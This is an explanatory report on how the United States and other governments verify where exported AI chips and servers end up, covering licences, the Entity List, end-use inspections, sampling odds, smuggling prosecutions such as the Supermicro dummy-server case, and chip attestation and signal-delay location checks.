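# How governments verify where exported dual-use AI systems are used, and how far the evidence can be trusted

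## What is exported and what has to be verified

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technologies may leave the country and who may receive them. Many of the items they cover are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military (or repressive) uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses dual-use exports and enforces the rules on them. BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, a section of the Export Administration Regulations, describes a dual-use item as one with both civil applications and applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. The regulations also cover purely civilian goods and some military goods not covered by the separate US rules on arms exports.

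Artificial intelligence fits the definition of dual-use unusually well. In a 2024 rule, BIS called it a "quintessential dual-use technology" and counted better access to health care, education and food among its benefits. A radar set or a machine tool suits a limited range of jobs, so an inspector can make a fair guess at its purpose. A server full of AI chips runs whatever program its operator loads, and it looks the same whether it is tutoring schoolchildren or picking out targets in satellite photographs. A government that licenses the sale of such servers therefore learns rather little about their use by inspecting them.

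### Hardware, rented computing power and models

Hardware is the most familiar kind of AI export. Under US controls of October 2022, revised in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), chips above a set level of performance (category 3A090) and the servers that contain them (4A090) need a licence for export to China and a number of other countries. The official concern is that they could help China develop AI-powered military systems. A server has a serial number and an address, so someone can check it in person, but it can change hands several times before it reaches its user. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how customers buy directly from the chip designer Nvidia, from server builders such as Super Micro or Dell, or through distributors that work with a scattered network of small resellers.

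Foreign customers can also obtain computing power without anything being shipped to them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that remote access generally means using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity there. BIS used to advise that such a service was not subject to the export regulations, since the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), by the mid-2020s the law barred Chinese-headquartered firms from buying top AI chips but seemingly let them rent the same chips by the hour in neighbouring countries. BIS moved to restrict this route with a November 2026 rule.

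Software and trained models are harder still to follow. The core of a trained model is its weights, a long list of numbers fixed by training and stored in a file. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so a model has no single location to confirm, and the seller's copy gives no information about the others. The United States created a control category (4E091) for the weights of the most advanced models, but BIS announced that it would not enforce the wider rule to which the category belonged, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the bureau has now removed it. Some general prohibitions remain. Avellar and Grunewald note, for example, that Americans who help to train AI models may need a licence if they know that the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for organisations headquartered in countries under a US arms embargo.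 Those rules depend on what a person knows about the use, which is difficult to find out.

### Licences and the Entity List

An export licence is a government's permission to send a stated item to a stated recipient, usually for a stated purpose. *Export Controls* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the American procedure. The exporter applies to BIS, which screens the application against its internal watch lists and refers it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each department recommends approving the application, denying it or returning it without action. If they disagree, the case goes up through a dispute procedure, after which BIS records the decision. BIS then monitors the export and may send officials to visit the foreign recipient before or after shipment.

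BIS processed 24,782 licence applications in fiscal year 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, an increase of 53 per cent. The part of the bureau that reviews them had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024.

Approval often comes with conditions, and these create much of the work of verification. In January 2026, as BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) records, the bureau began to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, where the applicant meets certain requirements. The text in the Federal Register (2026) includes these:

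- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States.
- The final recipient must screen its own customers, so that no unauthorised party gains remote access to the chips.
- A qualified third-party laboratory in the United States must test every shipment before it leaves.

A third party tests the chips in a laboratory, but only before they leave the country. The screening requirement covers what a Chinese company will do afterwards, on its own premises, with customers BIS may never meet. A licence can contain both conditions, even though the evidence for them differs greatly in quality.

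The United States controls exports by recipient as well as by item and destination. Its Entity List names foreign parties to whom nobody may send specified items without a licence. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), the list began in February 1997 as a warning about organisations that might divert exports to weapons of mass destruction programmes, and the grounds for listing have since widened to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. (Diversion is the passing of an exported item to a user, place or use that the government did not authorise.) Exporters can still apply for a licence to supply a listed party, but BIS usually starts from a presumption of refusal. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides on changes to the list.

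To add a party to the list, the regulation as published by BIS requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the party has been involved in such activities or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This is a judgement of risk, and the party need not have broken any export rule. A company's listing is therefore not evidence that a given batch of chips reached it.

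A listing also does not automatically extend to legally separate subsidiaries. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule to cover any firm at least half owned by listed parties, but then suspended it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports the latest extension of that suspension. While the suspension lasts, whether a sale is lawful may depend on whether the buyer is a branch of a listed company, which the listing covers, or a subsidiary, which it may not cover.

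### Where is it, who has it, what is it doing?

Avellar and Grunewald define verification as obtaining information that determines, with high confidence, whether someone has violated export controls. They divide it into three parts. End-location verification checks whether the chips remain in the authorised place, end-user verification checks which organisations acquire the computing power or gain access to it, and end-use verification checks what those organisations do with it. Officials often speak of "end-use monitoring" as though it were one task.

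Each question requires different evidence. Investigators can check location through inspections, serial numbers and signals from the chips. To identify the user, they need company registers, ownership records and customer lists. For use, they mostly have the customer's declared purpose, which they can compare with its known line of business, and the operator's logs of how much computing each customer consumed.

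A government has to verify where exported servers are, who is using them and what for, and evidence of one does not establish the others. Suppose an American manufacturer sells 1,000 servers to a cloud firm in a third country, which says it will rent them to local businesses. An inspector who visits the data centre, finds 1,000 working servers and matches every serial number has confirmed their location for that day. But 700 of them may be working for a customer who signed up through an intermediary and whose parent company is on the Entity List. Even if every customer is a genuine local business, an engineering company among them could be simulating the airflow around cars or around missiles, and its registration papers would be the same in either case. If reliable logs show that 600 servers spent the month on weather forecasts, the other 400 may still have left the building.

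The answers also go out of date at different speeds. Servers are heavy and usually stay in place, whereas a cloud firm can take on a new customer in an afternoon. American law has begun to reflect this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November 2026 rule can require a new authorisation for chips already installed abroad if the use of their computing capacity changes, even if the chips have not moved.

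The location of an exported system is easier to verify than its user or its use. Avellar and Grunewald rate ten verification methods by how reliably each would detect a violation. Three of the six methods for location, including on-site inspection, are rated "high". None of the four methods for identifying the user or the use is rated above "medium". Comparing a customer's declared purpose with its line of business is rated "low", because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a front company with a plausible business. These ratings are the judgement of two researchers and do not come from trials, but the reasoning is easy to follow, since a server has a physical location that can be checked, while a buyer can misstate what the server is for.

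Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the American chip controls rely on the ability to verify who uses the chips after the sale and for what, and to detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. Verification can only detect a discrepancy. Somebody still has to investigate it and, if the violation is real, impose a penalty.

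### How the answers reach legislators and the public

Very few legislators will ever inspect a foreign data centre themselves, so they depend on other people's accounts, and the public does so even more. These accounts take three main forms. A briefing is an account that officials or intelligence agencies give to ministers or legislators, often in closed session and often classified. A statutory report is one that a law requires an agency or company to make, with contents the law prescribes. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, for instance, BIS had given Congress ten reports by mid-2025 on its work to identify and control emerging technologies. An independent audit is an examination by a body that did not sell, buy or license the item and does not answer to those who did. GAO's review of BIS, which Senator Charles Schumer requested, is an independent audit, although it examined the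 licensing system as a whole and did not trace particular shipments.

All three channels pass on evidence gathered by other means, from inspections, company records, informants or the chips themselves. An account can therefore be wrong because the people who gathered the evidence missed something or were deceived, or because accurate information was lost or distorted before it reached the reader.

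GAO found failures of the second sort within the executive branch. BIS writes background reports that assess the risk posed by foreign parties to a transaction. It keeps them on a classified website that only a limited number of Defense and Energy staff can access, and Energy officials told GAO that they do not always know that a report exists. Officials at the reviewing departments said they had sometimes recommended denial only to trigger the dispute procedure, in which more information becomes available. Defense officials also said that BIS had removed agreed conditions from seven licences without consulting them. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five, but said that these either repeated assurances the exporter had already given or did not apply to the transaction. The officials who had asked for the conditions discovered the change only when they looked up old licences as precedents.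 A legislator who relies on a summary of the same files is unlikely to be better informed than those officials were.

How far an account can be trusted depends on five qualities of the evidence for it. One is coverage, meaning how many of the exported items the evidence covers and for how much of the time since they left. A visit to one data centre on one day may cover few of the items and little of that time. Another is timeliness, since even a complete and accurate inventory from last year does not show where the servers are now.

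Whether evidence is independent depends on who produced it, and the field is weak on this point. Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of the methods they propose rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or the owner of the chips. Ansari finds the same dependence in the rules that governments apply to AI training, because none of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom has an independent technical means of confirming the computing figures that developers report. An independent auditor does not solve this problem if the underlying records all come from the party under examination. For example, GAO asked BIS for the analysis behind BIS's estimate of how many staff it needed, but BIS did not supply the model. GAO could therefore report the omission but not assess the model.

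Evidence should also be hard to fake, because even a scrupulous outside inspector can be deceived. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald discuss, American prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China, and that the scheme involved showing inspectors dummy machines with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers in place of the real ones.

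Finally, evidence differs in whether an outsider can check it. GAO describes its data, interviews and auditing standards, so a sceptical reader can at least see where to object. A classified briefing gives the public no such detail, though it may rest on better evidence. An intercepted message between two smugglers is probably harder to stage than a row of dummy servers, but hardly anyone outside the agency that intercepted it can examine it.

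## Fixing what the buyer and seller declared

An inspector who counts 800 AI servers in a Kuala Lumpur data centre cannot tell whether any are missing without knowing how many should be there. If the export papers list 1,000, 200 are unaccounted for. Avellar and Grunewald observe that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips those are. They allow for one exception, where an inspector knows only that a very large order went to a certain address and finds a building there too small to hold it. That is reason enough to investigate, even without serial numbers.

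In the United States, BIS holds the quantities and end users named in licence applications and export filings, but these show the total shipped over time rather than what a site holds now. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only foreign data centres that BIS has approved in advance, under the Data Center Validated End User scheme, must keep such logs and report twice a year.

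### What the record contains

A usable record has six elements, and no single document supplies them all.

| Element | Documents that supply it | Who writes them |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers | Inventory list, receiving log | Data centre operator |
| Quantity | Purchase order, commercial invoice, export filing | Buyer and exporter |
| Site | Air waybill or bill of lading, warehouse receiving report | Carrier and recipient |
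| Owner | Register entries, details of shareholders and parent companies | Buyer, sometimes checked by the seller |
| Declared use | End-use statement | Buyer |
| Permitted users | Licence and its conditions, list of remote users where BIS asks for one | BIS, from information the buyer and seller supply |

Most of these documents come from the parties to the sale, but comparing them is still worthwhile because a false account has to stay consistent across all of them.

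In the comparison Avellar and Grunewald describe, a reviewer picks a random sample of chips and first checks that the licence, invoice, purchase order, export filing and end-use statement agree on the parties, the quantities and the destination. The reviewer then compares these documents with the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading and the warehouse's receiving report to see whether the goods moved as declared. BIS, the exporter or an accredited private auditor could do the review. BIS already has the legal authority, though it is unclear how systematically the agency uses it.

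Document tracing usually ends at the first resale. Once a foreign reseller owns the chips, following them further means reading that company's books, which is seldom practical without its government's help. Avellar and Grunewald therefore see the purpose of tracing more narrowly, as confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not themselves selling to prohibited customers.

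### Checks before shipment

Before a sale, the buyer normally signs an end-user statement giving its identity and the purpose of the purchase. The seller then does its own know-your-customer check to find out who the buyer is, who owns it and what it wants the equipment for. The seller ordinarily collects a name, an address, a date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose adding the beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own the company), their percentage holdings, the directors, facility addresses and a signed assurance that the use is not military.

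The seller screens these names against the Entity List and several other government lists, including those of sanctioned parties and military end users. A newly founded front company will pass, because nobody has listed it yet. Tracing its ownership may expose it. Commercial platforms search corporate filings for a buyer's links to listed parties, but can miss one if their data are old or incomplete.

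BIS also publishes a list of "red flags", or warning signs of a suspect sale. Examples are an order out of proportion to the buyer's needs and a configuration unsuited to the country where the buyer says it will install the machines. A seller that sees a red flag must ask questions. Sellers also may not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from talking about the intended use. Without this ban, sellers could escape liability by avoiding such information, because a chip designer or server builder is generally not liable for what happens after a resale unless it knew that the reseller meant to divert the goods.

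Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that knowledge here includes "an awareness of a high probability", and that recent enforcement cases have shown that a buyer's own certification is not enough when other facts suggest it is false.

A seller can also use registry filings and annual reports to check whether the declared use fits the buyer's business. The seller should ask questions if, for example, a small biology laboratory orders about as much computing power as a cloud company would.

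Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document tracing as "low", the same rating they give the line-of-business comparison, and that of enhanced customer checks as "medium". These ratings are again judgements, not test results. "Low" means that a moderately resourced adversary acting alone could defeat the method. "Medium" means that the method gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated adversary can get round it.

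One American prosecution suggests that "medium" is about right for customer checks. Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* (2026) summarises charges against three men over an order placed in October 2023. According to the charges, one of them claimed to represent a company in Thailand and ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips. He signed certifications that the equipment was not intended for China and paid more than $20 million towards the order. During a compliance review, the chip manufacturer could not verify a legitimate end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through, as did a second order for 500 servers in the name of another Thai company. If the charges are accurate, the seller's inquiry worked even though the signed certifications were worthless. The number of similar orders that get through is unknown, because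 successful deceptions don't appear in counts of refused sales.

### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) contains the most detailed declarations the agency requires for AI chips. It applies to chips exported directly from the United States to China and Macau that have a total processing performance (TPP, the regulatory measure of computing power) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. To get case-by-case review, the seller must make nine certifications.

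Some declarations concern the chip itself. The seller states its performance figures and explains any change to them since launch. An independent laboratory then confirms that the chips do not exceed those figures. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, own no stake in any party to the sale and earn nothing from the export except its testing fee. It need not test every chip, but it chooses the sample. The test is good evidence, but only that the chips leaving the country are no more powerful than the licence says.

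Other certifications protect American supply. The seller must show that exports will not delay orders from customers in the United States or take up factory capacity needed for them. The 50 per cent cap on shipments to China and Macau serves the same purpose. It limits the total TPP exported there to half the total TPP of the same product shipped within the United States from its launch to the date of the application. Since every chip of a given model has the same TPP, a seller that has shipped 1,000,000 chips domestically may export up to 500,000. BIS can check this against sales records without visiting China.

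Five of the nine certifications concern who will have the chips and what they will do with them:

- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and no prohibited party will get remote access.
- The recipient has described its procedures for screening its own customers.
- The seller has listed the intended remote users located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
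- A recipient that rents out computing power will not pass on models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.
- The seller has described the physical security at the recipient's site.

The seller relies on what the Chinese recipient tells it for most of this. In the rule, BIS commits to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" by any methods it thinks appropriate, but the rule doesn't specify how often.

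Most public information on how the rule has worked comes from licensing records released by Congress, which cover December 2025 to 11 May 2026. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba received approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it sought, so BIS was evidently prepared to cut a request, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD received approval for everything they asked for. But the committee also said, as quoted in RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), that every application from Nvidia and AMD described the risk of diversion as "low", so that answer does not help officials decide which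 buyers to examine more closely.

Screening against lists also goes out of date quickly. Tencent had been on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies since January 2025, but that list is separate from the Entity List, and BIS still approved 150,000 chips for the company. Business Today notes that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were briefly on the Pentagon's list in February 2026 and returned to it in June, after BIS had approved their purchases. Of these four companies, a screening against that list in May would have found only Tencent.

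In April 2026 Nvidia applied to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service in Hong Kong. According to research by the New York Times and Strider Technologies, as reported by the conservative news site RedState, the buyer's parent company belongs to Jiangsu Lettall Electronic. That firm also owns 80 per cent of a manufacturer of components for Chinese radar and missile systems. The shared owner is a reason to question a declaration of low risk, but it does not prove that the chips were meant for missile work. The committee also alleges that Nvidia's requests relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts", which remains unproven.

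Approvals are a poor guide to deliveries. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August, and that each buyer had to keep most of its US allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, and announced in November that it had stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason.

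Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. An inspector sent to a mainland data centre named in a licence might therefore find empty racks for a lawful reason. These figures don't show whether the recipients' customer checks work.

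### How paper fails

Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into the smuggling of Nvidia chips, has produced both admissions and allegations. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, released in December 2025, reports that the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China funded the scheme.

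*Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*, a local news report from Covering Katy, describes how Hsu inspected a consignment of chips in North Carolina in November 2024 and then sent papers describing them as "Computer Servers". The chips went to Singapore and then to Hong Kong without the required licence.

The department also announced charges, not yet proven, against two other men in the operation, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Prosecutors allege that Gong's associates bought chips through straw purchasers, who claimed that the customers were in the United States or in countries where no licence was needed. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described the contents as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly agreed to have inspectors conceal that the goods were going to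 China. If this is true, the conspirators falsified the record before the chips left the country, and BIS had no licence application to examine. The sale and the export would each have looked ordinary, and only someone who could connect them would have seen that chips sold for domestic use were leaving as computer parts.

All the claims about the Earthmade Computer scheme are still allegations. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announced the arrest of Greg Lui, the company's owner, on 1 October 2026, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), Lui and others allegedly gave manufacturers false documents naming users in Malaysia and Singapore, where such hardware could be sent without a licence. Freight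 forwarders then allegedly sent the servers on to China.

One transaction in the indictment involves 27 servers with H100 chips, bought for about $7.6 million. A packing list showed shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, prosecutors say, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. The packing list may well have been accurate, but it covered only the first leg of the journey, so even a careful check against the airline's records would have found nothing wrong.

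### What documents can establish alone

Investigators can find inconsistencies between two accounts from documents alone. For example, the email about the 27 servers, if genuine, contradicts the declaration that the end users were in Malaysia or Singapore. But an inconsistency may also be due to a clerical error or a delayed shipment, so somebody has to follow it up.

These declarations can also establish liability. A buyer who has signed a statement of end use cannot easily claim later that nobody asked, and a seller whose files contain an unresolved red flag will struggle to plead ignorance. Foreign resellers are also liable under the American rules. However, Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS itself can impose only civil penalties, while criminal cases depend on the Justice Department securing an arrest or extradition. Hsu's exports went ahead on false shipping papers, which later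 became part of the case against him.

Documents cannot establish where a server is today. A bill of lading records where a server was shipped, and it stays accurate even if the server is later moved. A serial number identifies a server only if the sticker is on the right one. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say the conspirators used a hair dryer to move the stickers. One of the three defendants has pleaded guilty, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Documents also cannot establish how a server is actually used. The buyer signs the end-use statement before the equipment has run any programs, so at best it is an honest account of what the buyer intends.

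## Confirming where the equipment is

To learn where a server is now, a government has to send someone to look at it, have part of it sent back, or get a response from its chips. The United States relies mostly on visits.

### The end-use check

BIS calls these visits end-use checks. A pre-license check takes place before the bureau decides on an export, and a post-shipment verification after the goods have arrived. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) sets out the procedure in five steps:

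1. **Targeting.** A specialist at BIS searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for high-risk shipments, users and destinations, and proposes which of them to check.
2. **Scheduling.** The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. The officer who will make the visit then arranges it with the US embassy and the host government.
3. **Inspection.** An export control officer stationed abroad, or an agent sent for the purpose, visits the shipment's final destination and collects evidence.
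4. **Documentation.** Within five days of the check, the specialist records the results and recommends a rating, which a supervisor approves or changes.
5. **Reporting.** After a bad result, the specialist puts the parties on an internal watch list. If there are signs of a violation, the specialist also opens an investigative lead. If the officer could not complete the check, the specialist nominates the parties for the Unverified List, a public warning to exporters.

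Each check receives one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the end user is fully complying with the licence and the regulations in using the item. "Unfavorable" means the officer found signs of non-compliance, such as diversion or unauthorised use. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, as happened in 94 of 676 checks relating to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

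A favorable rating implies more than an officer can normally establish on a visit, because counting servers and matching serial numbers is evidence only of where the servers are. An unverified rating is hard to interpret because it covers both companies that restrict access to their buildings and companies that the officer cannot find at all, even though a missing company is usually more suspicious.

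### Consent and advance notice

An American export officer has no police powers in Malaysia. A site visit depends on the company's cooperation and, in practice, on the host government's consent, so BIS has to tell both in advance. If either refuses, BIS can make future exports harder, but it still doesn't know where the servers are.

Advance notice also gives a dishonest owner time to prepare, so it does the least harm when the inspector examines things that take a long time to fake. An owner who has sold 20 of 1,000 servers could perhaps borrow 20 for a day, but one who has sold all 1,000 needs convincing substitutes. If the servers are supposed to be running, the owner also has to account for their power supply and cooling, which nobody can install in a week.

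Germany and Switzerland inspect some of the weapons they export, and both seek the buyer's consent to inspections before the sale. Switzerland changed its rules in 2012, after Swiss hand grenades sold to the United Arab Emirates turned up in Syria. Its licensing authority can now reserve the right to check on site that a buyer has kept its promise not to re-export. Germany adopted a narrower scheme in 2015, which began with small arms and light weapons sold to state buyers in countries outside the European Union, NATO and a few close partners. The buyer agrees to inspections when it signs the end-use certificate, and refusing one puts later deliveries at risk.

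A promise to allow inspections works best when the buyer is a government that expects to buy weapons again. A cloud company founded last year may have no such reason to keep its promise, but a seller of AI servers could still write a right of inspection into the contract.

### How many servers to check

An inspector at a large site can examine only some of the servers. Suppose 10 per cent of the servers on the export records are missing. A serial number picked at random from the records then has a 90 per cent chance of belonging to a server that is present. The chance that 29 picks all do is 0.9^29, or about 5 per cent, so checking 29 serial numbers has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing server. The size of the site makes little difference to that figure.

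The inspector has to choose serial numbers from the records and then ask to see those machines. If the inspector chooses from the machines on display, all 29 in the sample will be present, no matter how many others are missing.

If the owner has put a replica in place of each missing server, and the inspector recognises a replica one time in five, the probability that a single check exposes the gap falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent.

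| State of the site | Chance that one check exposes the gap | Chance after 29 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% missing, nothing in their place | 10% | 95% | 29 |
| 1% missing, nothing in their place | 1% | 25% | 299 |
| 10% replaced, replicas recognised one time in five | 2% | 44% | 149 |
| 10% replaced, replicas never recognised | 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

Even 44 per cent is probably too optimistic. The calculation treats each replica as an independent chance of detection, but replicas from one workshop look alike and the same person examines all of them. If only one inspector in five can tell a replica from a server, the chance of detection after 29 checks is about 19 per cent, and it cannot exceed 20 per cent even if the inspector examines every machine. In that case, a better test of each machine would help more than a larger sample.

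### The Supermicro case

The prosecution over Supermicro servers, mentioned earlier for its dummy machines, provides the most detailed public account of an alleged attempt to defeat a physical inspection. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, released in March 2026, names the defendants as Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the manufacturer, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The account below is the prosecutors', and no court has tried the case.

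Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls "Company-1", to order servers as if for the firm's own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

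According to the indictment, as described in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to have the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

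Prosecutors say the defendants prepared for the company's August 2025 audit by filling storage sites with thousands of non-working dummy servers. The real servers had already gone to China. Some of the same dummies were allegedly used again in December 2025, when the Commerce Department came to do a post-shipment verification. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker unpacking the dummies, moving labels and serial-number stickers, and putting the servers back into the manufacturer's boxes. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

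The Department of Justice calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not give the officer's rating, so the case does not prove that the December visit failed. If the allegations are true, however, they show how much work a smuggler will put into a visit known about in advance. A few thousand metal boxes cost little compared with the $2.5 billion worth of servers at stake.

Part of the account no longer rests on allegation alone, because Sun has pleaded guilty. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that his plea, in October 2026, covered four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His plea does not establish what the other two men did. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending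 AI chips to China*. The same article says Sun will be sentenced in September 2027 and Liaw's trial will start on 2 November 2026, but the trial seems to have been postponed. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that it was moved to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence.

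Supermicro itself is not a defendant. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company describes the alleged conduct as a breach of its policies and says it is cooperating with the investigation. Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that the authorities there complained of limited cooperation from Supermicro, which says it has been responsive.

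### Tests that a replica would fail

A visual check compares a machine's exterior with a list, and the dummies allegedly looked like the listed servers. But the setting was odd, because Company-1 had supposedly needed billions of dollars' worth of servers, yet an inspector would have found them packed in boxes in a rented warehouse. The inspector could reasonably have asked when and where they would be installed, and then visited the data centre named in the lease.

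Switching a machine on is the simplest test of whether it is real, because a dummy will not start. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether equipment works and look for signs of tampering with the stickers. They also suggest that the company submit its representatives' names and credentials beforehand, so the inspector can check them at the door.

Attestation gives stronger evidence because it tests the chip's identity as well as whether the machine works. An advanced AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. Someone can easily move a sticker to another machine, but the key stays in the chip. The inspector must make sure that the signature comes from the machine in the room and not from another machine over a network.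 Because attestation takes longer than reading a label, Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening with serial numbers first and using attestation to confirm.

Power consumption is a cruder check. Ansari notes that facilities already meter it and that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. A hall full of replicas would not draw the megawatts that thousands of busy servers need. But this check would not have exposed Company-1, whose servers were supposed to be in storage and so not drawing power. Power readings alone also cannot distinguish AI chips from other computing equipment that uses a lot of power.

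An unannounced visit by the officer would have left no time for the alleged work with the stickers, but it would have faced the problem of consent discussed above. A private auditor could avoid that problem with a contractual right to arrive without warning. However, prosecutors say that Chang arranged a friendly auditor, so someone other than the seller's sales staff or the buyer would have to choose the auditor.

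Avellar and Grunewald propose a way for BIS to inspect chips without visiting the owner. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a central register and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check and return them. If Company-1's chips were really in China, it would have had to find the selected ones, take them out of working servers and bring them back over the border within two days.

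Meeting the deadline doesn't prove where the chip was, because a flight from Hong Kong to Singapore takes only about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want owners to use an established courier, which makes it harder to send the chip from somewhere else. Embassy staff would also need secure storage and training to recognise a replica or a chip with a swapped serial number.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that return requests would not burden owners much, since data centres replace faulty chips anyway. A study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45 per cent needed replacement each year. The comparison is fair if requests are spread thinly over all exported chips, but it considerably understates the burden on small sites. At that rate, a site with 1,000 chips would replace four or five a year, whereas it would take 29 requests to have a 95 per cent chance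 of detecting a 10 per cent loss there.

Video inspection is cheaper than a visit but easier to stage. The inspector can watch through fixed cameras or direct an employee carrying a camera through the building. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods "medium" and regard AI-generated video as a serious threat. To make deception harder, the inspector can ask for unexpected actions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code, and can require cameras that sign their footage cryptographically. Video could be useful for following up an earlier visit, but a camera shows only what is in front of it, so the dummy servers in their boxes could have passed for real ones.

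### Location by signal delay

A chip that can prove its identity can also provide evidence of its location, because signals take time to travel. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark sends a signal to a chip and receives the answer 2 milliseconds later, the signal has covered at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 200 kilometres from the landmark. A round trip to a chip 2,600 kilometres away, roughly the distance from Singapore to Hong Kong, takes at least 26 milliseconds. An answer received in Singapore after 2 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip is not in Hong Kong, provided that the chip itself produced the answer.

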